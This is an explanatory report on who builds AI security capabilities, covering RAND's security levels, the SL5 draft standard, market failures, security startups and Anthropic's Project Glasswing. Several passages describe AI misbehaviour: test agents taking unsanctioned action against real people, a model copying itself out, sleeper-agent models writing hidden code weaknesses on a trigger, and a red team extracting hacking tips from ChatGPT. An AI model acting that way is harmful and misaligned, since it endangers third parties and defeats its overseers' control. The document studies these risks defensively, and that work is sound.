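# Private and Public Development of AI Security Capabilities, and Industrial Policy for Security Startups

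## What AI security capabilities are and who builds them

Artificial intelligence (AI) security capabilities are the tools, skills and facilities used to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, defend other computer systems with AI, and test AI models for dangerous abilities. Private companies, government agencies and nonprofit organisations build them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, employ their own security staff and buy tests and tools from startups. Intelligence agencies know how states break into networks, partly from their own hacking operations.

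The question of who should build which AI security capabilities became pressing in 2026, when AI models began to break into well-defended test networks without human help and the White House issued two directives on AI security. Some of the answers involve industrial policy, which is deliberate state action to build up a chosen industry or change what it makes. The industry here is small and made up largely of young companies.

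### Three kinds of capability

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and avoids both the cost of training it and the company's monitoring and usage limits. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

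RAND identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing employees to an armed break-in, so protecting AI systems involves securing buildings and people as well as code. One defence is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models run to terabytes, so a low enough cap makes copying them impractically slow even for an attacker who has got past the other defences. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps were very effective and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were useless and would severely disrupt ordinary work.

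AI can also defend systems that don't use AI. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's published source code. One team ran six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work, and had a person check the results. The teams identified 407 weaknesses, some of which departments already knew about, for £13,000 in model usage fees, excluding staff time. One flaw let any outsider run commands on a machine by posting a specially worded comment, which the machine processed, on a code repository behind a key digital service. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one. The centre warned that the models produce candidate flaws far faster than people can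 check them.

The remaining kind of capability is testing. Testers give a model a task that would be dangerous in the real world and see whether it can complete it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its early range required a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, UK AISI had built a much harder network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, as UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do,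 which is more than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The United States also has a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking ability of AI models. The White House settled the details in August 2026, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). It had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

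### Where security meets safety

AI safety is a wider field than AI security. It covers any harm an AI system might cause, including accidents such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose. AI security deals with adversaries who want to steal a model, corrupt it or use it as a weapon. Much of this work resembles security work at banks and defence contractors.

AI security and AI safety overlap where the model itself behaves like the adversary. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The evaluation was meant to measure a security risk, but it resulted in a safety failure. Testing for dangerous abilities therefore belongs to both fields. So do some defences, since a locked-down network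 that keeps a spy from stealing the model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

### The five security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without saying whom it is secure against. RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

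| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals, capable groups on a low-priority job | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
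| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can mount over 100 such operations a year | Output caps enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

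The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 assumes that every employee is loyal. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The claim for SL5 is also weaker than the claims for lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them against real attacks. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels also don't cover everything worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, extends the scale to the research ideas behind a model, which a thief may pick up from a short conversation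 or a glimpse of a screen, so bandwidth caps don't protect them.

### What the top level demands

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5), and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Current best practice at frontier developers still falls short, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Task Force is a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. It released its first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and knowledge years ahead of anything public.

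They defend against that attacker by putting the whole development network behind an air gap, with no connection to any outside network. The network contains "weight enclaves", stricter zones for the machines that access the weights directly, each housed in a single building. Engineers cannot experiment with code inside an enclave, because its machines run only programs that have been tested and cryptographically signed. Any transfer too big for the capped connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

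The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence. They have unbroken walls, no windows where safety codes allow, shielding against stray radio signals, and paired doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

Companies cannot add most of these capabilities later. Builders have to install radio shielding as they put up the walls, and an AI chip's security features must be in the design before it goes to the factory. A developer therefore has to press its chipmaker years before it needs the chips. One current gap is that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, which an attacker may already control. Another is that commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack.

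The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to follow these rules now. The date is based on developers' own forecasts, including OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model's value would then come increasingly from research inside the company and less from sales, so it would be easier to accept an air gap, which prevents a model from serving customers over the internet.

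The draft standard still has large gaps. It requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but no known method does this reliably against a skilled adversary. Private employers may be unable to vet staff deeply enough without government help. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, those pursuing aims their makers did not intend, as insider threats, but have not yet written specific defences against them. Still, the draft had help from insiders. Its acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency.

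### The producers

Frontier developers protect their own weights and run their own tests. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule that out.

Security startups sell testing, tools and advice to AI developers. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model's ability to attack real software and hardware. Its success rate on "hard" challenges was 39%, against 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks. The field is small enough that the same people have several roles in it. Irregular's chief executive, for example, co-wrote the RAND report that set the five security levels, according to the firm's *Securing AI Model Weights* page.

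Nonprofit evaluators test models without selling a security product. METR, a well-known nonprofit evaluator in California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Evaluators and startups that are not part of the developer or the government are called third-party evaluators.

On the government side, Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written in June 2026 by an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the main American bodies:

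- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and secures classified networks. Its AI Security Center works with companies on protecting frontier technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and has also tested foreign models, such as China's DeepSeek V4.
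- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends most civilian federal networks and advises 16 critical sectors. It lost about a third of its staff in a year.
- The 17 national laboratories of the Energy Department have supercomputers, and three of them combine classified facilities with deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research too risky or distant for most companies. One of its programmes aims to translate old software automatically into a safer programming language.

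UK AISI, the British counterpart to CAISI, was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. It has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and it says it was built to operate like a startup inside government.

### Four questions inside "public or private"

Whether a capability is public or private depends on four things: who pays for it, who does the work, who owns the result, and who decides how anyone may use it. The state can pay for a capability (public funding) without having its own staff build it (public production). An argument about one of these questions can also leave the others open. For example, an agency's secret knowledge of foreign hackers is a reason for its staff to do some of the work, but it has little bearing on who should own the product.

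The British state paid for the code-scanning sessions, and government teams did the work with pipelines they had built themselves. Private companies owned the models that found the flaws, and the departments decided what to patch.

UK AISI's attacks on commercial chatbots divide the work between government and industry in another way. Its red team, specialists who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Public employees carried out the attack with taxpayer money, but OpenAI owns the model and is responsible for repairing it. The institute gives its findings to the company, which tries a fix and reports back.

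One organisation can also own a facility that another operates. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an SL5 data centre that the government would own and a public-private partnership would run, an arrangement modelled on the national laboratories.

Private ownership does not guarantee private control either. In June 2026, as Horizon noted that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model that a company had built and owned.

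## Why the market may supply too little security

Companies already have good reasons to protect their AI models, so a government must justify paying for that protection or requiring more of it. The usual justification is market failure, meaning that companies acting in their own interest spend less on security than would be best for everyone. This argument has four premises: developers bear only part of the harm from a breach, the first company to spend more on security loses ground to its rivals, buyers cannot judge the quality of security, and some tools benefit companies that did not help pay for them.

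### Harm to other people

Nevo makes the points about harm and rivalry in his proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. Harm to people other than the decision-maker is an externality. In his example, a foreign state plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) in an AI system and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

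One objection is that developers themselves have strong incentives to protect model weights, which are valuable intellectual property. Nevo accepts this, as does Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. The externality argument is therefore weaker for ordinary theft by a competitor, where the owner is the main victim, and stronger for sabotage or for theft by someone who wants to use the model as a weapon.

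To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a security measure costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points. A breach would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $10 billion.

| | Developer alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $1 billion | $11 billion |
| Expected loss avoided | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $300 million | $300 million |
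| Net result | $200 million loss | $800 million gain |

The developer declines because it would be paying $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, even though the total gain is $1.1 billion before costs. A $200 million subsidy would let the developer break even. Making it liable for a fifth of other people's losses would have the same effect, since a breach would then cost it $3 billion, and a tenth of that is $300 million. A regulator could also require the measure.

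By the same arithmetic, the objection about intellectual property succeeds if a developer stands to lose $3 billion of its own, because it would then buy the measure without help. So the dispute is partly about how much the developer would lose, which outsiders can't see and the developer has a reason to understate when a subsidy is on offer.

The example supports public money or rules, but it doesn't show who should do the work, because the benefit is $1.1 billion whether the developer's engineers, a startup or a government agency installs the measure. Using agency staff needs another justification, such as lower cost or knowledge the developer can't get.

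### Rivalry between developers

Nevo also argues that American AI companies compete so intensely that a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind if its rivals do not do the same. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he was not very confident in the figure. A rival that skipped the expense could spend the money on chips and researchers.

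As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' published safety plans. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those plans predate the models of 2026. They also don't show that rivalry caused these weak commitments, since a company might decline to promise SL5 because nobody yet knows how to reach it.

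Competition can also improve security, if customers prefer the more secure product. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with companies, investors and officials. It concludes that businesses and governments tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers, so a developer that sells mainly to them has more reason to invest in security. Ladish gives the historical example of home computers, which were plagued by malware in 2000. Microsoft, Google and Apple have since made ordinary software much harder to attack, but he thinks the best state hackers kept up and can still get into almost any target if they are willing to pay for it.

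Customers don't press developers to secure models they never use. CNAS warns that AI used only inside the company that built it is harder for outsiders to see and for governments to manage. If more of a model's value comes from internal use, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, customers will have the least influence over security when the models are most worth stealing.

Better incentives alone may not be enough. According to Ladish, China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, even though the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property and badly wanted to protect it. The hackers broke into less secure companies in the supply chain and worked their way inwards. AI developers also depend on many suppliers, so security would remain a hard technical problem even if developers had stronger incentives to improve it.

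### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A customer can see what a security product costs but not which attacks it would stop. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. Even professionals find the new AI security products hard to assess. In *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), a vice president at the technology reseller Presidio describes trying to judge which young companies are worth backing. The firm increasingly has to distinguish products of lasting use from narrow features.

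Markets can produce the missing information. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses four ways: insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and the checks investors make before investing. Insurers already charge less to companies with good cyber defences and refuse some with poor ones. Similarly, when commercial property premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners fitted new roofs to get a better rate.

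Moreira Tomei and colleagues express the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment to a company as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain that return is, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. An audit or an insurance policy raises the investment's value by reducing the uncertainty, so a company may buy one even if no law requires it.

However, E(X) includes only the company's own returns unless someone deliberately adds the harm that others suffer. In the earlier example, a perfectly informed insurer would charge for the developer's $1 billion loss but not for the other $10 billion, unless the law made the developer liable for it. Better information solves the problem of judging quality but does not remove the externality. CNAS therefore recommends that legislators settle liability for AI incidents in advance, alongside more disclosure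 and support for insurance.

AI insurance also has problems. Insurers can't easily inspect how a model works, and many businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to claims across several industries at once. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

### Tools that everyone can use

Security research often helps companies that did not pay for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that there are too few top specialists for each frontier developer to build its own defences against tampering. It wants one set of tools that all developers can use. But a developer that paid for them would give its rivals the same protection, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

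The normal commercial solution is a specialist vendor that builds a tool once and sells it to many customers. This works well for products that thousands of businesses need, but less well when the only likely customers are a handful of frontier developers, or when the valuable part is a research finding that anyone can copy after publication.

### A model of safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through a related problem mathematically. In this model, published in October 2026, one provider sells access to an AI model and several competing businesses build it into their products. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies make their decisions in this order:

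1. The provider chooses how much to spend on making the AI model safer.
2. Each business negotiates its access fee with the provider.
3. Each business chooses how much safety work to add.
4. The businesses choose how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

Accidents cost the businesses money, through fines or a damaged reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider's safety work helps every business, while a business's own work helps only itself. A business's cost per unit sold is

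c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the business's own safety work and *n* is the provider's. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general work carries over to a particular business. The term *b* is the part of the accident cost that safety work can reduce, *β* sets how quickly that part falls, and *a* is the cost that remains even with a perfectly trained model. Each extra unit of safety work helps less than the one before.

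The provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But negotiation gives it only a share of the gain, so it may invest less than the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profit. When businesses pay a flat subscription and also do some safety work themselves, a provider whose bargaining power gets it a share φ of the gain invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the best amount for the industry. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount. The businesses would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

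Competition among the businesses has the opposite effect on their own spending. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain is their loss, the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, however, because it leaves each business with less profit and less reason to invest, while giving the provider more customers who benefit from its work. Total safety spending can therefore fall as the first few competitors enter and rise once there are many.

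Tsoy and Nevo describe different kinds of rivalry, so Tsoy's result does not directly answer Nevo's concern. In Tsoy's model, safety work lowers a business's costs and never delays its product. Nevo is concerned with developers for whom security takes money and time away from the race to build a better AI model. Tsoy finds that several competing providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. This does not support the idea of a race to the bottom, but the calculation leaves out the delay that would drive one.

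The model covers everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified answers and excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers, so the provider can underinvest even without counting that externality. The model applies to security indirectly, though Tsoy points out that its cost formula has the same form as one Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

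Tsoy also finds that a regulator could raise investment by setting minimum safety standards, but strict standards cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. The earlier example differs because the developer becomes liable for losses that nobody in the industry was paying for.

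### What investors and larger vendors buy

The market is supplying some AI security. Cybersecurity companies of all kinds raised $18 billion in 734 funding rounds in 2025, up 37% on the year before, according to Momentum Cyber, an investment bank, whose figures were reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). AI security became the most heavily funded category. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) reports that companies built around AI accounted for 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals that year, a wider category that includes companies using AI to defend ordinary systems.

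In 2026 the money went to fewer companies. Cybersecurity firms completed 383 funding rounds in the first half of the year, 24% below the three-year average, according to Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026). AI security still accounted for more than a third of American cybersecurity seed deals (a startup's first substantial funding) in the third quarter, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). Most of the AI security startups in those deals were building ways to secure AI agents.

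The larger funding rounds also paid mainly for products that ordinary businesses use. Cyera, which helps companies track and protect their data, raised $600 million in June 2026 at a $12 billion valuation. It raised another $400 million in September (Whiting, *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*, 2026). Its chief executive said big companies must be able to trust what AI agents can see and do before using more of them. HiddenLayer raised $100 million and plans to spend some of it on securing AI coding agents while they run (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026). Tenex, which uses AI to fight cyberattacks, raised $250 million (Bloomberg Government, *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools*, 2026). Armadin reached a valuation of more than $2.5 billion as investors backed defences against AI-driven attacks (Business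 Standard, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026).

Established vendors are buying these startups quickly. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Market Review Q1 2026* (2026) counted 108 cybersecurity acquisitions in the first quarter, of which 12 were in AI security, already more than in all of 2025. Those 12 had a disclosed value of $916 million, more than any other category, according to Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Capital Markets in 2026*. Momentum Cyber is a bank that advises on such deals and gains from enthusiasm about them, but individual purchases are easy to identify. In July, Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security, and two days later Okta said it would buy Permiso. Both buyers wanted technology for securing AI agents.

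In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care said he expects many of the remaining products to become features of larger ones. He would bet on the survival of tools that decide, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. He expects larger platforms to absorb model scanning, which checks model files for signs of danger, and tools that only detect malicious instructions hidden in an AI's input. Cisco, 1Password and Check Point have already made purchases of this kind.

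AI developers are also buying security startups. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to acquire one in March 2026 and that Anthropic was among the companies with significant cybersecurity deals in October. The prospect of a sale encourages investors to fund more startups, but a sale may also leave rival developers without a supplier they had relied on.

### Defences that lack a buyer

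Almost all of these products protect businesses that use AI. Far less money appears to go to protecting the most capable models from hostile states, or to detecting whether someone has tampered with them. Software Strategies Blog, an analyst's site, found only 13 funded companies that focus on securing AI systems and the applications built on them, with $414 million in combined funding. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. The same blog elsewhere reports $3.6 billion in funding for ten startups that secure AI agents.

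The gap is clearer for tampering. IFP is most worried about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a specific phrase or condition triggers different behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to put hidden weaknesses into the code it wrote, but only when its instructions gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training at the time did not remove this behaviour. An attacker could try to do the same by secretly adding material to a developer's training data or altering the model during training.

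IFP finds that none of the organisations that might work on this problem has both the motive and the means. Frontier developers are racing to improve their models. Nonprofit research groups depend on donations and are too small. CAISI concentrates on evaluations, and may lack the authority and money for basic research. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, addresses the right problem but is too small and lacks close contact with the developers. IFP therefore proposes a $250 million public pilot in which some teams would try to plant sleeper agents and others would try to find or prevent them.

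Venture capital is a poor fit for this work. Care advises founders to show investors a customer with a budget, a measurable outcome and a predictable sales process. A startup selling a sleeper-agent detector would struggle to show a measurable outcome, because a customer whose detector finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the detector has failed. Zorz reported that startups now usually need about $3 million in yearly recurring revenue to raise the next round after seed, up from about $1 million a few years ago. It would be hard to earn that much from the few companies that train frontier models.

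Defences against the most capable states have a different problem, which is the size of the investment they need. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than all cybersecurity companies combined raised in 2025. He thinks even one is unlikely to be built without government support. No developer is required to build one, and a developer that did would lose online sales because the data centre would be air-gapped.

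Some of these defences do have buyers. Frontier developers pay firms such as Irregular to attack their models, and the government pays for TrojAI. Funding figures also sort startups by product rather than by the attacker they stop, so they may miss defences that work against both spies and criminals, such as a tool that limits what an AI agent can do. The claim that there is no buyer is closest to true for complete SL5 facilities, which are enormously expensive and for which demand is mostly hypothetical. For tampering, few defences are available even to a willing buyer. IFP knows of no method that detects or prevents sleeper agents, and the data screening that the SL5 draft standard requires is still unreliable.

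## The case for private firms: speed and expertise

When the market won't supply a defence, a government can pay a company to build it instead of building it itself. People who prefer this give four reasons, which concern only who should do the work. They argue that the scarce experts work in firms, that firms see new models first, that firms can hire, buy and change course faster than agencies, and that firms have to make their tools useful because customers are paying for them.

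### Where the experts work

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) writes that much of the critical expertise in AI security sits in universities, startups and leading AI companies rather than in government laboratories. The memo gives no headcount and includes universities, so it supports only the claim that the experts work outside government. What private teams have built is better evidence that firms have the skills.

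In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company specialising in formal methods, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has some property, which another program can check step by step. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), which took about 20 person-years to verify. Few ordinary projects could commit that much labour. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that they no longer need to in order to verify their software.

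The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude turned these tests into theorems and wrote 180 million lines of proof.

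A fuzzer can try only a sample of inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. For 239 of the tests, the proofs show that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Attackers can often take control of a program through a memory error, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it.

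This guarantee holds only for a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, and only for the functions that the test programs reach. It also doesn't mean that the library gives correct results. An image library that turned every photograph black would pass, as long as it didn't crash. The seL4 proofs go further. They show that the kernel's code does what its specification requires and that it enforces rules about which programs can reach which data. The 20 person-years of work on seL4 therefore produced a much stronger guarantee about a single program, and multiplying them by 123 would greatly overstate the work Claude saved. Even so, Claude found bugs in these libraries that had gone unnoticed for years.

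Irregular, a startup formerly called Pattern Labs, does security research for several AI developers at once. It runs simulations in which a frontier model is either the attacker or the target. According to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, OpenAI has cited its tests in the safety documents for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind researchers have used its platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. It wrote a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, the practice of running a model inside protected hardware so that even the machine's operator can't read the weights or the users' data. It also helps the UK government assess the hacking abilities of frontier models. By the time of that publication, the firm had raised $80 million, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and reported yearly revenue in the millions.

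This is Irregular's description of itself, but most of it can be checked against the developers' own publications. A developer's security team would also struggle to copy Irregular's position. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's staff attack an unreleased model, but both companies will let in an outside specialist, which then learns from each. A government agency can hold the same position, as UK AISI does.

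The premise is weaker for espionage. People who train and test models know how models fail, but they don't necessarily know how an intelligence service recruits an employee or tampers with a shipment of chips. Irregular advertises that it combines AI research with experience of attacks by states, and its staff includes national security experts. Some of the knowledge it sells therefore probably comes from government service.

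CAISI's first joint benchmark, published in October 2026, drew on both kinds of knowledge. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI built a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, then tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

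Scale contributed its skill at building tests, while the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks. The first product came 20 months after the two announced their partnership in February 2025, so working with a private partner evidently does not guarantee speed.

### Who sees a new model first

A developer can work with its newest model for weeks or months before anyone else has it. Anthropic used that head start for defence in Project Glasswing. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step attack, and decided against a general release because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that eleven launch partners would use the model to look for flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026): the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom;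 the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; Cisco; Apple; and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already had the model for several weeks.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners searched their own code and the open-source software they rely on. Anthropic separately scanned open-source projects and reported what it found to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

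Three early finds give an idea of what the model could do:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

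The maintainers had fixed all three before the announcement. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Nobody outside Anthropic, whether a private firm or a government agency, could have started this work in April without its permission. A security startup that wasn't on the list was no better placed than an agency left off it. Early access is therefore an argument for relying on frontier developers rather than private firms in general, and an agency can share in it by agreement, as UK AISI does with its priority access.

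The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn point out in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the Chinese company Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. Early research suggested it might match the leading American models at cybersecurity. Once such models are on sale or free to download, government teams can use them too, as the British departments did when they scanned their own code.

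### Finding flaws and fixing them

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The comparison is not controlled, since the browser had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder.

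By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July and another 5,500 from its open-source scan, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that is a guess about partners who didn't reply, and they may have found less than those who did. Outsiders can't check the figures because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own software without announcing each flaw.

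Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source scan, so outsiders can follow it. The May column below covers only flaws rated high or critical, while the November column covers all severities.

| Stage | Serious flaws, May 2026 | All flaws, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Reports to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
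| Patches | 75 | 629 |

People checked 1,752 of the model's candidates in the May column and found that 1,587 were real flaws, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. The numbers fall mainly because people have to confirm each flaw, report it, and write and test a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. About one in seven reports had led to a patch by May, and about one in eight by November, although many of the later reports were probably recent.

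The November figures are in dispute. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones in two months during which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that it covers only the entries marked "fixed" in one ledger, while maintainers had published repairs for 629. Cornelißen also found that Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine applies only to the 17% that outside firms checked, and that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

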